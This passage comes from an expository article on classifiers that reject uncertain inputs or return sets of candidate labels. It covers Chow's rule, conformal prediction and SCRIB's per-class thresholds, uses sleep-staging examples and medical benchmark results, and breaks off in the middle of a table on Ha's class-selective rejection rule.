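# Returning several candidate labels when a classifier is unsure: label sets as rejection and as explanation

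## Classifiers, rejection and sets of labels

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to a species or a scan to a diagnosis. Most classifiers return exactly one label for every input, even when the evidence is weak. Researchers have developed two alternatives. A classifier with a reject option can withhold its answer, usually so that a person decides instead. A set classifier can return several candidate labels, one of which should be correct. The two ideas overlap, and researchers disagree about what a set of several labels is for. SCRIB, a method that Lin and co-authors presented in 2022, treats every such set as a rejection and the listed labels as an explanation of the doubt. Other researchers treat the set as a partial answer or as a shortlist for an expert.

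### From an input to class scores

Sleep staging is a convenient example. A technician goes through a night's recording of brain waves and eye movements and assigns each 30-second stretch to a stage. The stages used here are wake, N1 (the light sleep just after dropping off) and REM (rapid-eye-movement sleep, when most vivid dreams occur). Real scoring has two more, but using three keeps the numbers small.

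A neural network trained for this task computes one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which yields positive scores that sum to one. Logits of 2.53, 2.44 and 0, for instance, become roughly 12.5, 11.5 and 1, and after division by 25 they are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04. Call the stretch of recording with those scores input A, and set two others beside it:

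| Input | Wake | N1 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The top label is "wake" every time. Its reliability depends first on the true class probability, the actual chance that an input with these features belongs to the class. If the scores in the table equal the true class probabilities, "wake" is wrong on half of inputs like A and on 30% of inputs like C. A better network using the same features could not reduce those errors, because the features do not determine the stage.

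The trained network, or base classifier, only estimates these probabilities, and its estimates can be poor. A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, illustrate this with weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% to 80% chance of rain on 50 days and it rains on 38 of them, the forecasts are about right, but if it rains on only 20, they were much too high. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, traces this partly to training, which can overfit the probabilities without overfitting the choice of label. Overconfidence is dangerous in medical imaging, where physicians review the images on which the model has low confidence, because a confident mistake would not get that review.

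The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, the temperature, chosen on labelled data kept out of training. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together without changing their order. At a temperature of 2, input C's scores change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The top label is still wake, but C would now be rejected under a rule that accepts only labels scoring at least 0.6.

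Even this repair assumes that each calibration example has one settled label. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested this assumption on data where many people had labelled the same item, with about 51 annotators per image in one collection and 100 per sentence pair in two others. For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the annotators' full spread of answers, then measured the squared distance between the model's scores and that spread. The temperature fitted to single labels did worse in all nine configurations, by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. Dogah fitted the other temperature to the same measure used for the comparison, so it was almost certain to do better. The size of the gap is more informative, and suggests that the standard correction does little harm where people mostly agree but leaves scores much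 too sharp where they do not.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading badly printed characters as a decision problem in which rejection is one of the possible actions. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of c, between 0 and 1. If the most probable label has true class probability p, naming it has an expected loss of 1 − p, while rejecting has a loss of c whatever the true label is. Chow's rule is therefore to reject when 1 − p exceeds c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c.

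The rule minimises the expected total loss from errors and rejections. Suppose that c is 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.6, and that the scores of A, B and C are the true class probabilities. The rule accepts "wake" for C, with an expected loss of 0.30, and rejects A and B, with a loss of 0.40 each. Labelling A or B would have an expected loss of 0.50. If the three inputs are equally common, the rule's average loss is about 0.37, compared with 0.43 for labelling everything and 0.40 for rejecting everything.

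Many users cannot put a price on a rejection, particularly when errors cost lives and rejections cost staff time. Chow's paper already offered an alternative aim, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate (the share of inputs on which the system accepts no single label). Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the choice of aim matters less than one might expect. They compared the cost-based problem with two others: accepting as many inputs as possible while the error rate among accepted inputs stays under a target, and minimising that error rate while accepting at least a fixed share. All three lead to the same strategy. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss and rejects when that loss exceeds a threshold, with at most a coin toss for inputs exactly on the line. Only the threshold differs. (Franc and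 colleagues call the accepted share "coverage", a word with another meaning in conformal prediction.)

Chow's rule also doesn't need exact class probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2. Once the probability of a class is known to exceed 0.8, the rule predicts that class, whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

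Chow's rule decides whether to reject from the largest probability alone. A and B share the same largest probability, 0.50, so the rule treats them identically whatever the rejection threshold. A technician who is told only that both were rejected cannot tell that the doubt in A is between wake and N1, with REM nearly ruled out, while the doubt in B is between all three stages.

Another weakness is that the proof of optimality assumes exact knowledge of the true class probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed theoretically that a single cut-off can fail when the probabilities contain errors. If a classifier overestimates one class and underestimates another where the two overlap, the common cut-off accepts too many inputs of the first and too few of the second. Separate cut-offs for each class can correct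 this. On optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland with five crop and soil classes, separate cut-offs gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at rejection rates up to 20%, for both classifiers tested. However, the researchers tuned the cut-offs on the same test pixels that they used for the comparison, and a rule with five adjustable numbers will nearly always look better than a rule with one when tuned that way.

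### Sets of labels

In *Set-valued classification*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) define a set classifier as a function that maps each input to a subset of the possible labels. The subset can contain one label, such as {wake}, or several, such as {wake, N1}, or it can be empty. The data are the same as in ordinary classification, with exactly one correct label per input.

Set classifiers are easily confused with multi-label classifiers because both can return several labels. In multi-label classification, several labels can be true at once. An encyclopedia article can belong to "physicists", "Nobel laureates" and "1918 births", and each category has its own probability of applying, so the probabilities can add up to more than one. A set classifier is used when only one label is true. For example, a 30-second stretch of sleep has one stage in the data, so the set {wake, N1} means that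 the stage is wake or N1, and the probabilities of all stages sum to one.

In some datasets, a picture that shows several objects has one label only because the annotators recorded only one. Chzhen and colleagues show a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which a banana, an orange and a green apple appear together but the official label is "banana". A set containing all three fruits would describe the photograph fairly, although only one of them would be scored as correct.

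Two quantities describe how well a set classifier performs. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label (miscoverage is the probability that it does not), and average set size is the expected number of labels returned. Either is trivial to perfect alone; for example, a classifier that always returns every label has complete coverage but is useless.

The reject option fits within this framework. Chzhen and colleagues point out that an accepted label corresponds to a single-label set and a rejection to either the empty set or a set of several labels. A threshold rule is a set classifier that includes every label whose score reaches a cut-off. With a cut-off above one half, at most one label can qualify, since two such scores would sum to more than one. At a cut-off of 0.6, the threshold rule is exactly Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.4, and it returns {wake} for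 C and the empty set for A and B. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 gives {wake, N1} for A and B and still gives {wake} for C.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labelled examples to build label sets with a chosen coverage, whatever the quality of the base classifier. The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. For a classifier, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out a simple form of it:

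1. Train the base classifier on one part of the labelled data and keep another part, the calibration data, out of training. Suppose there are 99 calibration examples.
2. For each calibration example, subtract the base classifier's probability for the correct label from one. The result, the conformal score, is high when the classifier gave the truth little probability. If C were a calibration example and the technician had marked it N1, its conformal score would be 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.
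3. Choose the permitted miscoverage α, sort the n conformal scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 90% coverage and 99 examples this is 100 × 0.9, the 90th smallest.
4. For a new input, include every label for which one minus its probability is no greater than that value.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.82. Step 4 then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.18:

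| Input | Wake, N1, REM | Chow's rule at c = 0.4 | Conformal set at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.46, 0.04 | reject | {wake, N1} |
| B | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | reject | {wake, N1, REM} |
| C | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | wake | {wake, N1} |

The conformal sets separate A from B, which Chow's rule could not do. Chow's rule does distinguish A, which is nearly a tie, from C, which is not. The conformal sets group these two together because a set records only which labels passed the cut-off, not by how much.

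A value as high as 0.82 indicates that the base classifier often gives the correct label little probability. With a better classifier, the 90th smallest score might be 0.45 and the cut-off 0.55. C would then receive {wake}, and A and B would receive empty sets. If the top label is correct more often than the chosen coverage requires, the procedure can leave some inputs without any label and still meet its target.

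The guarantee comes from ranking the new example's conformal score, computed with its unknown true label, together with the 99 calibration scores. If the new example is the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. Whenever it does, the set contains the true label. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact range for this probability, which is between 90% and 91% for 99 calibration examples, ties aside. The guarantee doesn't require good scores. If the classifier's outputs were random noise, the sets would be random selections of labels, large enough to contain the true label nine times in ten but useless to a reader.

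The phrase "no different in kind" stands for an assumption called exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable, so the data can't show which came last. Independent draws from one unchanging population satisfy this assumption. The 90% guarantee no longer holds if the assumption is violated, which can easily happen with sleep recordings, for example when the 99 calibration stretches come from four healthy volunteers and the new stretch comes from a patient with sleep apnoea, or when the hospital replaces its electrodes after calibration.

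Even where exchangeability holds, the 90% coverage is an average over inputs. If the scores of A, B and C are the true class probabilities, their sets contain the correct stage with probabilities of 0.96, 1.00 and 0.90. For an input with probabilities 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, only wake reaches the cut-off of 0.18, so the output is the single label {wake}, which is wrong 32% of the time. Larger sets for other inputs bring the average up to 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this form of the method tends to undercover hard groups of inputs and overcover easy ones, so the coverage figure does not give the error rate of accepted labels.

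A conformal method at the 95% level guarantees that, in the long run, 95% of patients will receive a set that contains their disease. This is easily misread as a statement about an individual patient. Bellotti and Zhao, for example, describe a patient for whom the method returns two of four possible diseases, and they conclude that the disease is "either B or D with 95% probability". The guarantee does not support that conclusion, and a method that did would need further assumptions. Chzhen and colleagues report a known result that, where the features vary continuously, no method can guarantee coverage at each input for every possible distribution of the data, except with trivial sets.

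The average is also taken over possible sets of calibration data. Another 99 examples would have produced a slightly different cut-off. With so few examples, long-run coverage varies from one cut-off to another, around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. More calibration examples reduce that spread.

### Ambiguity and novelty

Inputs A and B are doubtful because their features fit more than one class. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call refusing to label such inputs "ambiguity rejection". The ambiguity may arise because the classes overlap in the data, or because the model is too limited, as when a classifier can draw only straight boundaries but the true boundary is curved. More training data of the same kind would not fix either problem.

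Novelty rejection, by contrast, applies when an input is unlike anything in the training data. A sensor may have broken, the population may have drifted, or someone may have designed the input to mislead the classifier. The true class probability can still be clear, at least to a technician, but the base classifier was not trained on similar examples from which to estimate it.

The distinction matters because an ordinary classifier can make only one of these refusals. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that standard neural networks, decision trees and logistic regression learn how the label depends on the features but not how common the features are. Softmax makes the problem worse in one respect, since its outputs sum to one for any input. A recording from an electrode that has fallen off the scalp might receive 0.97 for wake, 0.02 for N1 and 0.01 for REM. Chow's rule at a cost of 0.4 would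 accept the label, and the conformal cut-off of 0.18 would return {wake}.

Detecting the loose electrode requires a model of the inputs themselves. One common design puts a separate filter before the classifier. The filter learns the region that the training examples occupy and rejects any input outside it. Another design models features and labels jointly and can in principle support both kinds of refusal, but Hendrickx and colleagues caution that the joint distribution is hard to estimate when there are many features, as there are in any raw recording of a night's sleep.

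## The view that more than one label means rejection

A sleep laboratory that wants to automate scoring needs to know whether a technician still has to look at each stretch of recording. *SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022) starts from this question. A technician has to look when the software returns two labels or five, but not when it returns one. The paper therefore treats every set with more than one label as a rejection, and argues that average set size overlooks the difference between a model that is certain and one that is not.

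Average set size and the number of stretches sent to the technician can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one set classifier returns a single stage for 40 of 100 stretches and two stages for the other 60. Another returns a single stage for 80 and all five stages for 20. The second has the larger average set size, 1.8 against 1.6, but it sends only a third as many stretches to the technician. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, make the same point about conformal methods. A second label may require a person or a change of workflow, so the extra work is out of proportion to the one label added.

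Treating sets this way also turns a guarantee about coverage into one about the whole system. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model proposes a robot's next action and a conformal method builds a set of options. The robot acts if the set has one option and otherwise asks a person. If the set contains the right action, the robot takes it, either alone or with help. The conformal method limits how often the right action is missing from the set, so it also limits how often the robot fails. This assumes that the person always picks correctly.

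With two classes, a set with both labels excludes nothing, so it is hard to read as anything but a rejection. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a medical triage rule that defers a case for standard review if its set holds both labels or none. A single negative label releases the case without review, but a single positive label flags it for urgent attention, so a human may still review a case when the classifier accepts one label. Rejections can also be very common. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), which predicts early birth from the electrical activity of the uterus, coverage was close to the intended 90%, but 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes.

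### Errors on hard classes

The other argument for SCRIB concerns which inputs the errors fall on. Sleep stage N1 is hard to recognise because it lies between wakefulness and deeper sleep. It matters clinically, partly because measuring how long a patient takes to fall asleep depends on finding where sleep begins. Lin and colleagues object that a rule aimed only at low overall error rejects N1 far more often than other stages, and also gets N1 wrong when it does accept.

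Suppose a rule accepts any top label that scores at least 0.8. Few true N1 stretches receive an N1 score that high, so the rule rejects most of them. Some look so much like wakefulness that wake scores 0.85, and the rule accepts "wake" as their label. Most of the labels it accepts for true N1 stretches are then wrong. If 50 true N1 stretches receive a single label and 40 of those labels are "wake", the accepted-label error within N1 is 80%.

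The overall error rate barely reflects this, because N1 is rare. In the held-out part of Sleep-EDF, one of the datasets Lin and colleagues used, 4,464 of 83,905 stretches are N1. A classifier that mislabelled all of them and got everything else right would have an overall error of 5.3%. When Lin and colleagues gave a single-threshold rule an overall error target of 5%, it met the target on both of their sleep datasets but had an extremely high error on N1. To fix this, they give each class its own limit on accepted-label error.

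### One threshold per class

SCRIB is a threshold rule with a separate threshold for each class. It uses only the base classifier's scores and does not retrain it. With illustrative thresholds of 0.45 for wake, 0.25 for N1 and 0.15 for REM, the three inputs come out as follows:

| Input | Wake, N1, REM | Set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.46, 0.04 | {wake, N1} | reject |
| B | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | {wake, N1, REM} | reject |
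| C | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | {wake} | accept "wake" |

Chow's rule gave A and B the same output, and the conformal cut-off of 0.18 gave A and C the same output. These thresholds give A, B and C three different outputs.

A low threshold for N1 can prevent another stage from being the only label in the set. An N1 score of only 0.25 is enough to put N1 in the set beside wake, which sends the stretch to a technician. SCRIB can therefore keep N1 stretches from being labeled wake without changing how readily it accepts REM.

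With separate thresholds, SCRIB can also accept a label that is not the most probable one, which Chow's rule never does. If the thresholds are raised to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.25, C still gets {wake}, but A now gets {N1}, because its N1 score of 0.46 is above the N1 threshold while its higher wake score of 0.50 is below the wake threshold. This can be sensible if the base classifier tends to score N1 too low, or if errors on N1 matter more.

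B gets no label at all under these higher thresholds. A label set is empty only when every score is below its threshold. Since the scores sum to one, this can happen only if the thresholds sum to more than one. The higher thresholds sum to 1.20, but the earlier ones sum to 0.85, so they always give an input at least one label. Conversely, if positive thresholds sum to more than one, an empty set is always possible, because dividing each threshold by their total gives scores that sum to one and are all below their thresholds. For 0.60, 0.35 and 0.25, these scores are about 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21, very close to B's. The condition depends on the scores summing to one, as softmax outputs do. SCRIB also accepts other confidence scores, which need not sum to one.

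*SCRIB* defines rejection as a set with more than one label, so on a literal reading an empty set is neither accepted nor rejected. However, the pseudocode in its preprint (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) counts an input as certain only if exactly one label remains, and a comment marks an input with no labels as "uncertain". Empty sets therefore add to the rejection rate that the algorithm minimises. Treating them as rejections is safer, but a technician who receives an empty set gets none of the explanation that candidate labels should provide.

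PyHealth, a software library that includes SCRIB, likewise counts every set whose size is not one as a rejection. While searching for thresholds, its SCRIB code by default treats an empty set as if it contained the top-scoring label, but the function that produces the final sets leaves empty sets empty. The search can therefore count an input as accepted even though the user later gets an empty set for it.

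Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, point out that an unusual input that fits no class can also cause an empty set. They offer two repairs. The first fills the empty set with the label from an ordinary classifier. The second lowers the thresholds step by step until every input has a label, adding as little ambiguity as possible. If a single label means acceptance, the first repair is risky because it would turn the empty set for B into an accepted "wake", which is wrong half the time if the scores are accurate.

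### Choosing the thresholds

SCRIB is designed to minimise ambiguity while keeping the accepted-label error within each class at or below a user-set limit. Ambiguity can mean the rejection rate, the average set size or a weighted mix of the two. Using thresholds has been proved optimal for average set size, but not for the rejection rate.

Since a search under several strict limits is awkward, SCRIB replaces the limits with penalties and minimises one number, the loss:

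L(t) = A(t) + Σₖ λₖ · max(0, rₖ(t) − qₖ)²

Here t is the list of thresholds and A(t) is the ambiguity they produce on the calibration data. For class k, rₖ(t) is the accepted-label error, qₖ is its limit and λₖ is the weight of the penalty. A class that stays within its limit adds no penalty. Lin and colleagues set every λₖ to 10,000, so exceeding a limit by one percentage point adds 10,000 × 0.01² = 1 to the loss, as much as rejecting every input. Because the excess is squared, exceeding it by a tenth of a point adds only 0.01, as much as rejecting another 1% of inputs. Minimizing the loss can therefore leave some errors slightly above their limits, even on the calibration data.

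The loss is hard to minimise because whether an input has one label depends on all the thresholds together. It also changes in jumps, as a threshold passes one example's score and then the next, so methods that follow a slope have little to follow. Lin and colleagues use coordinate descent, which changes one threshold at a time:

1. Start with a random threshold for each class, taken from the scores that the calibration examples received for that class.
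2. For one class, hold the other thresholds fixed, try the calibration scores for that class as thresholds and note the lowest loss. Do this for every class.
3. Of these best changes, make the one that lowers the loss most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no change to a single threshold helps.

This procedure can end at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they run it ten times from different starts and keep the result with the lowest loss. In the 2021 version, they also try 1,000 random combinations near each end point. Over 40 runs on ISRUC, another sleep dataset, this gave an average loss of 0.73 in about 10 seconds, compared with 3.1 in about 14 seconds for the best of four general-purpose optimisers.

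Step 2 takes the most computation. A naive search makes a fresh pass over all N calibration examples and K classes for each candidate threshold, so with N candidates the work grows with K × N². SCRIB avoids this by sorting the scores once and raising the threshold past them in order. Each time the threshold passes a score, only the label set of the example with that score can change, and it can only lose the label in question. The program tracks the number of labels in each example's set, the number of accepted examples in each true class, and how many of those are wrong.

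Take A, B and C as calibration examples, and suppose a technician marked them wake, REM and N1. Keep the thresholds for wake and REM at 0.45 and 0.15 and raise the one for N1:

| N1 threshold | A (truly wake) | B (truly REM) | C (truly N1) | Accepted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | {wake, N1} | {wake, N1, REM} | {wake, N1} | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | {wake, N1} | {wake, N1, REM} | {wake} | 1 | 1 |
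| 0.46 | {wake, N1} | {wake, REM} | {wake} | 1 | 1 |
| above 0.46 | {wake} | {wake, REM} | {wake} | 2 | 1 |

When C drops from two labels to one, the program adds one to the count of accepted N1 examples and, since the remaining label is wrong, one to the count of N1 errors. When B drops from three labels to two, neither count changes. When an example drops from one label to none, the program removes it from the accepted count and, if its label was wrong, from the error count. After each change the program needs only the K error rates to recompute the loss, so searching over one threshold takes work proportional to K × N. For ISRUC, with about 11,000 calibration stretches and five stages, that is roughly 56,000 operations, compared with more than 600 million for the naive method.

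The example also exposes a gap in the goal, because a class can meet its error limit by never being accepted. With a limit of 10% on N1 errors, accepting C as "wake" puts N1 90 points over and adds 8,100 to the loss. Rejecting all three inputs gives a loss of 1, if a class with no accepted examples counts as free of error. SCRIB was partly a response to the complaint that existing rules reject N1 too often, but it limits only the errors on N1. It minimises rejections over all classes together, so they can still fall mainly on N1. A laboratory that needs N1 labels without human help would also want a limit on the rejection rate within N1.

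### Error and rejection on four medical datasets

Lin and colleagues tested SCRIB on four medical datasets. Two of them, ISRUC and Sleep-EDF, contain recordings labeled with five sleep stages. The third has 8,528 electrocardiograms (ECGs), each showing a normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or mostly noise. The fourth has 5,508 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19, another viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia or none of these.

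For each dataset, the researchers took a trained neural network and randomly split the examples it had not trained on into a calibration half and a test half, repeating the split 20 times. They limited each class's error to 15% for the ECGs, where the network was weakest, and to 10% for the other datasets. SCRIB minimised the rejection rate in all these tests.

They compared it with three other rules. SGR (Selective Guaranteed Risk), which Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed in 2017, accepts the top label when its score passes a single threshold chosen to control overall error. LABEL, the method of Sadinle and colleagues, has a threshold for each class but limits the miscoverage of all sets, including those with several labels. The third rule is SCRIB with the same threshold for every class. Each cell below gives the average excess class error, followed by the rejection rate. Excess class error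 is the number of percentage points by which a class's error exceeded its target on the test half, or zero if it did not.

| Dataset | SGR | LABEL | SCRIB, one threshold | SCRIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 5.67; 56% | 6.43; 38% | 13.69; 78% | 3.71; 64% |
| ISRUC | 8.60; 43% | 4.23; 42% | 8.79; 30% | 1.78; 71% |
| Sleep-EDF | 16.90; 1% | 7.21; 20% | 16.32; 3% | 0.89; 34% |
| ECG | 46.23; 97% | 21.58; 66% | 7.71; 57% | 0.90; 80% |

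SCRIB came closest to the class targets on every dataset. The difference from the best competitor was statistically significant on all but the X-ray dataset. Only 34 of the held-out X-rays show COVID-19, or about 17 in each half before any rejection.

SGR and LABEL were at a disadvantage because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, they pursue other goals. The one-threshold version of SCRIB is a more informative comparison because it minimises the same loss as the full version. On Sleep-EDF it rejected only 3% of stretches and left an average excess of 16 points, despite an enormous penalty for such an excess. This is probably because a single threshold offers no good way to reduce N1 errors. A stricter threshold can reject N1 stretches that the network labelled correctly but with low confidence, while keeping those it mislabelled with high confidence.

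Meeting the class targets requires more human work. An eight-hour night contains 960 stretches of 30 seconds. At ISRUC's rates, SCRIB would leave about 680 of them to a technician and SGR about 410. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much harm the hidden N1 errors do, which the experiments cannot show. The random splits also put stretches from the same sleeper into both halves, which makes the targets easier to meet than they would be for new patients.

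Some of SCRIB's advantage might come from rejecting more, so Lin and colleagues also compared the two methods with SCRIB given SGR's goal, a low overall error rate. They plotted accuracy against the rejection rate and measured the area under the curve, where 100 would be perfect. SCRIB scored 90.8 and SGR 87.6 on ISRUC, and SCRIB scored 82.6 and SGR 77.0 on the ECGs. The two scored nearly the same on the X-rays and Sleep-EDF. This supports Fumera and colleagues' finding that several thresholds can beat one, here with thresholds set on separate calibration data.

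The rejection rates and average set sizes in the 2021 appendix also imply the average number of labels in a rejected set. On ISRUC it is about 2.1 of five stages, which narrows the choice considerably. It is about three of five on Sleep-EDF and about three of four on the X-rays. On the ECGs it is almost exactly four of four, so nearly every rejection there listed every possible label and didn't show which ones were in doubt. This happens because a loss based on the rejection rate penalizes two labels as much as four. Adding some weight for average set size, which SCRIB allows, would favor shorter rejected sets.

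The base classifiers date from about 2020. The network for the sleep data was small, and on ISRUC it mislabelled about a quarter of stretches when it had to label everything. Sleep staging has advanced a great deal since. *SLEEPYLAND*, from December 2025, combines several networks into a system that beat the best human scorer on both datasets where several people had scored the same nights, by 85.2% to 80.8% and by 80.2% to 75.9% on a measure that weights all stages equally. The figures for SCRIB are therefore a comparison of ways to decide when to reject, given the same scores, and do not show what diagnostic AI can do now. With a better base classifier, SCRIB could meet the same limits with fewer rejections. Lin and colleagues published the network's ISRUC predictions with their code, so others can try different decision rules on the same scores.

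People disagree about N1 too, and better networks do not remove that difficulty. *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* compared how sleep centres scored recordings from 50 people. Pairs of scorers agreed on 79.1% of stretches overall, but on only 51.3% of those that the majority called N1. *Polysomnography in Transition*, a review of overnight sleep testing, cites a meta-analysis in which agreement between scorers was 0.70 for wake and 0.24 for N1, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

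This weakens the argument from the robot. A person who knows the goal can usually tell a robot which action is right, but an individual scorer in the Sleep Revolution study matched the majority on only 65.6% of N1 stretches. That is an error rate of 34% against the majority, more than three times the limit Lin and colleagues set for their software. Sending a doubtful N1 stretch to one technician makes somebody responsible for it, but the answer may still be wrong.

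### Later designs with one label or a candidate set

The idea of showing several candidates only for uncertain predictions is at least as old as SCRIB. In 2021, *Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis on Multi-Scored Polysomnographies* described a sleep-staging tool that sorts its predictions by certainty. Nobody has to check the certain ones. When two stages have similar probabilities, the tool shows the technician both, with a likelihood for each, which shows how close the decision was.

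Wang and colleagues built the preference for single labels into conformal prediction. Their method is designed to keep P(more than one label) + λ × average set size low while maintaining a chosen coverage. For each input, it weighs the total probability of the labels in a set against a penalty for the set's size. The penalty is λ for one label, 1 + 2λ for two and 1 + 3λ for three, so going from one label to two adds 1 more than going from two to three.

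Suppose λ is 1 and each unit of probability covered is worth 7. For A, {wake} is worth 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, {wake, N1} is worth 6.72 − 3 = 3.72, and all three labels are worth 7 − 4 = 3, so the method returns {wake, N1}. For B the values are 2.5, 2.6 and 3, so it returns all three labels, and for C it returns {wake}. The method would never return exactly two labels for B, because any value of covered probability high enough to justify the surcharge also justifies adding the third label. The method uses calibration data to set this value so that it reaches the chosen coverage. In tests on images and on multiple-choice questions answered by language models, it returned single labels more often, sometimes by more than 20%, with little effect on average set size. However, it controls coverage over all inputs and does not limit errors among accepted labels, whereas SCRIB's main purpose is to limit those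 errors.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) separates rejection from the construction of label sets by first accepting or rejecting each input, then building sets only for the accepted ones. A set with several labels can therefore be an accepted answer, while a rejected case goes to a person or a more specialised model without any guaranteed list of candidates. In SCRIB, by contrast, the rejected cases are the ones that come with a list.

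*EM-SEC* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2025) returns one label or several, as SCRIB does, but trains the network itself to propose the candidates. One of the network's two output layers, or heads, gives each class an amount of evidence, zero or more. Dividing each amount by the total plus one gives a belief in each class. The beliefs add up to less than 1, and the difference is the uncertainty. If the evidence for wake, N1 and REM is 8, 1 and 0, the beliefs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and the uncertainty is 0.1. If the evidence is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the beliefs are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05, and the uncertainty is 0.5.

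The other head scores each class separately and proposes a candidate set of the classes whose belief exceeds their disbelief. It combines the beliefs in those classes into one belief in the set, which is multiplied by the first head's uncertainty. Suppose the candidate set is {wake, N1}, with a belief of 0.8. When the evidence is strong and the uncertainty is 0.1, the set receives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, less than wake's 0.8, so the output is wake. When the evidence is weak and the uncertainty is 0.5, the set receives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, more than wake's 0.25, so the output is {wake, N1}. The remaining 0.10 stays as uncertainty.

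Each training example has only one correct label, so ordinary training would teach the second head to propose only one class. Bezirganyan and colleagues therefore reduce the penalty for proposing other classes. In one version, the network learns a separate reduction for each pair of classes, so for a picture of a dog, adding "wolf" can carry a smaller penalty than adding "car".

They tested the design on two collections of small photographs. On the one with 100 classes, the sets contained 1.69 labels on average. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right output, the wrong one had the higher remaining uncertainty 86% of the time with the first head alone and 98% with both. These percentages do not support their conclusion that the method effectively eliminates the risk of incorrect predictions on this dataset, because they measure how well uncertainty ranks the outputs, not how many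 are wrong. The two percentages also appear to use different standards, since with both heads a set counts as right if it contains the true label. EM-SEC took about 4 seconds for 10,000 images with 500,000 possible classes, compared with 97 seconds for another set classifier, but it offers no limit on the error within each class.

Bezirganyan and colleagues also differ from Lin and colleagues in treating a set with several labels as an answer. They argue that a shorter list of options is more useful than a refusal when an expert makes the final decision. They keep rejection as a separate step for inputs that remain highly uncertain after the network has proposed a set.

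## The view that a set is a partial answer

The idea that several labels can be an answer is much older than EM-SEC. In *The optimum class-selective rejection rule*, Ha (1997) proposed that when an input is doubtful, a classifier should reject only the unlikely classes and keep the others. Ha called this class-selective rejection. The output is correct if the true class is among those kept.

On this view, each label the classifier rules out saves someone work, so a set of two candidates is more useful than a set of ten. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who only has to investigate the diseases left in the set. *A unified view of class-selection with probabilistic classifiers* (Le Capitaine, 2014) points out that once a program has narrowed a character from 26 letters to two, knowledge of the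 subject can often settle the choice. If a smudged letter between "h" and "t" is either "o" or "c", only "o" makes a word.

Sometimes nobody needs to narrow the set to a single label. del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde (2009), in *Learning Nondeterministic Classifiers*, describe software that grades beef carcasses on an ordered scale and returns a range of grades when it is unsure. The grades help breeders decide which animals to use as studs. If the whole range lies at the bottom of the scale, a breeder can turn the animal down without knowing the exact grade. SCRIB would count that output as a rejection and send it to an expert, even though the breeder can already decide. del Coz and colleagues count only the set of all classes as a rejection, because every other set rules out at least one class.

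### Ha's rule

To decide which classes to keep, Ha put a cost on errors and a cost on every label in the set. Let an error cost 1 and each label cost λ. (In other units, λ is the cost of a label divided by the cost of an error.) The expected loss of a set S is then

loss(S) = 1 − P(S) + λ × |S|

where P(S) is the sum of the true class probabilities of the labels in S, and |S| is the number of labels. Adding a label with probability p lowers the chance of an error by p and raises the cost of the labels by λ, so it changes the loss by λ − p. This change does not depend on what else is in the set, so the rule can consider each label separately. It includes a label when p is at least λ.

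With λ at 0.25, four labels cost as much as one error. If the scores of A, B and C are the true class probabilities, the losses are:

| Input | {wake} | {wake, N1} | All three | Best set |
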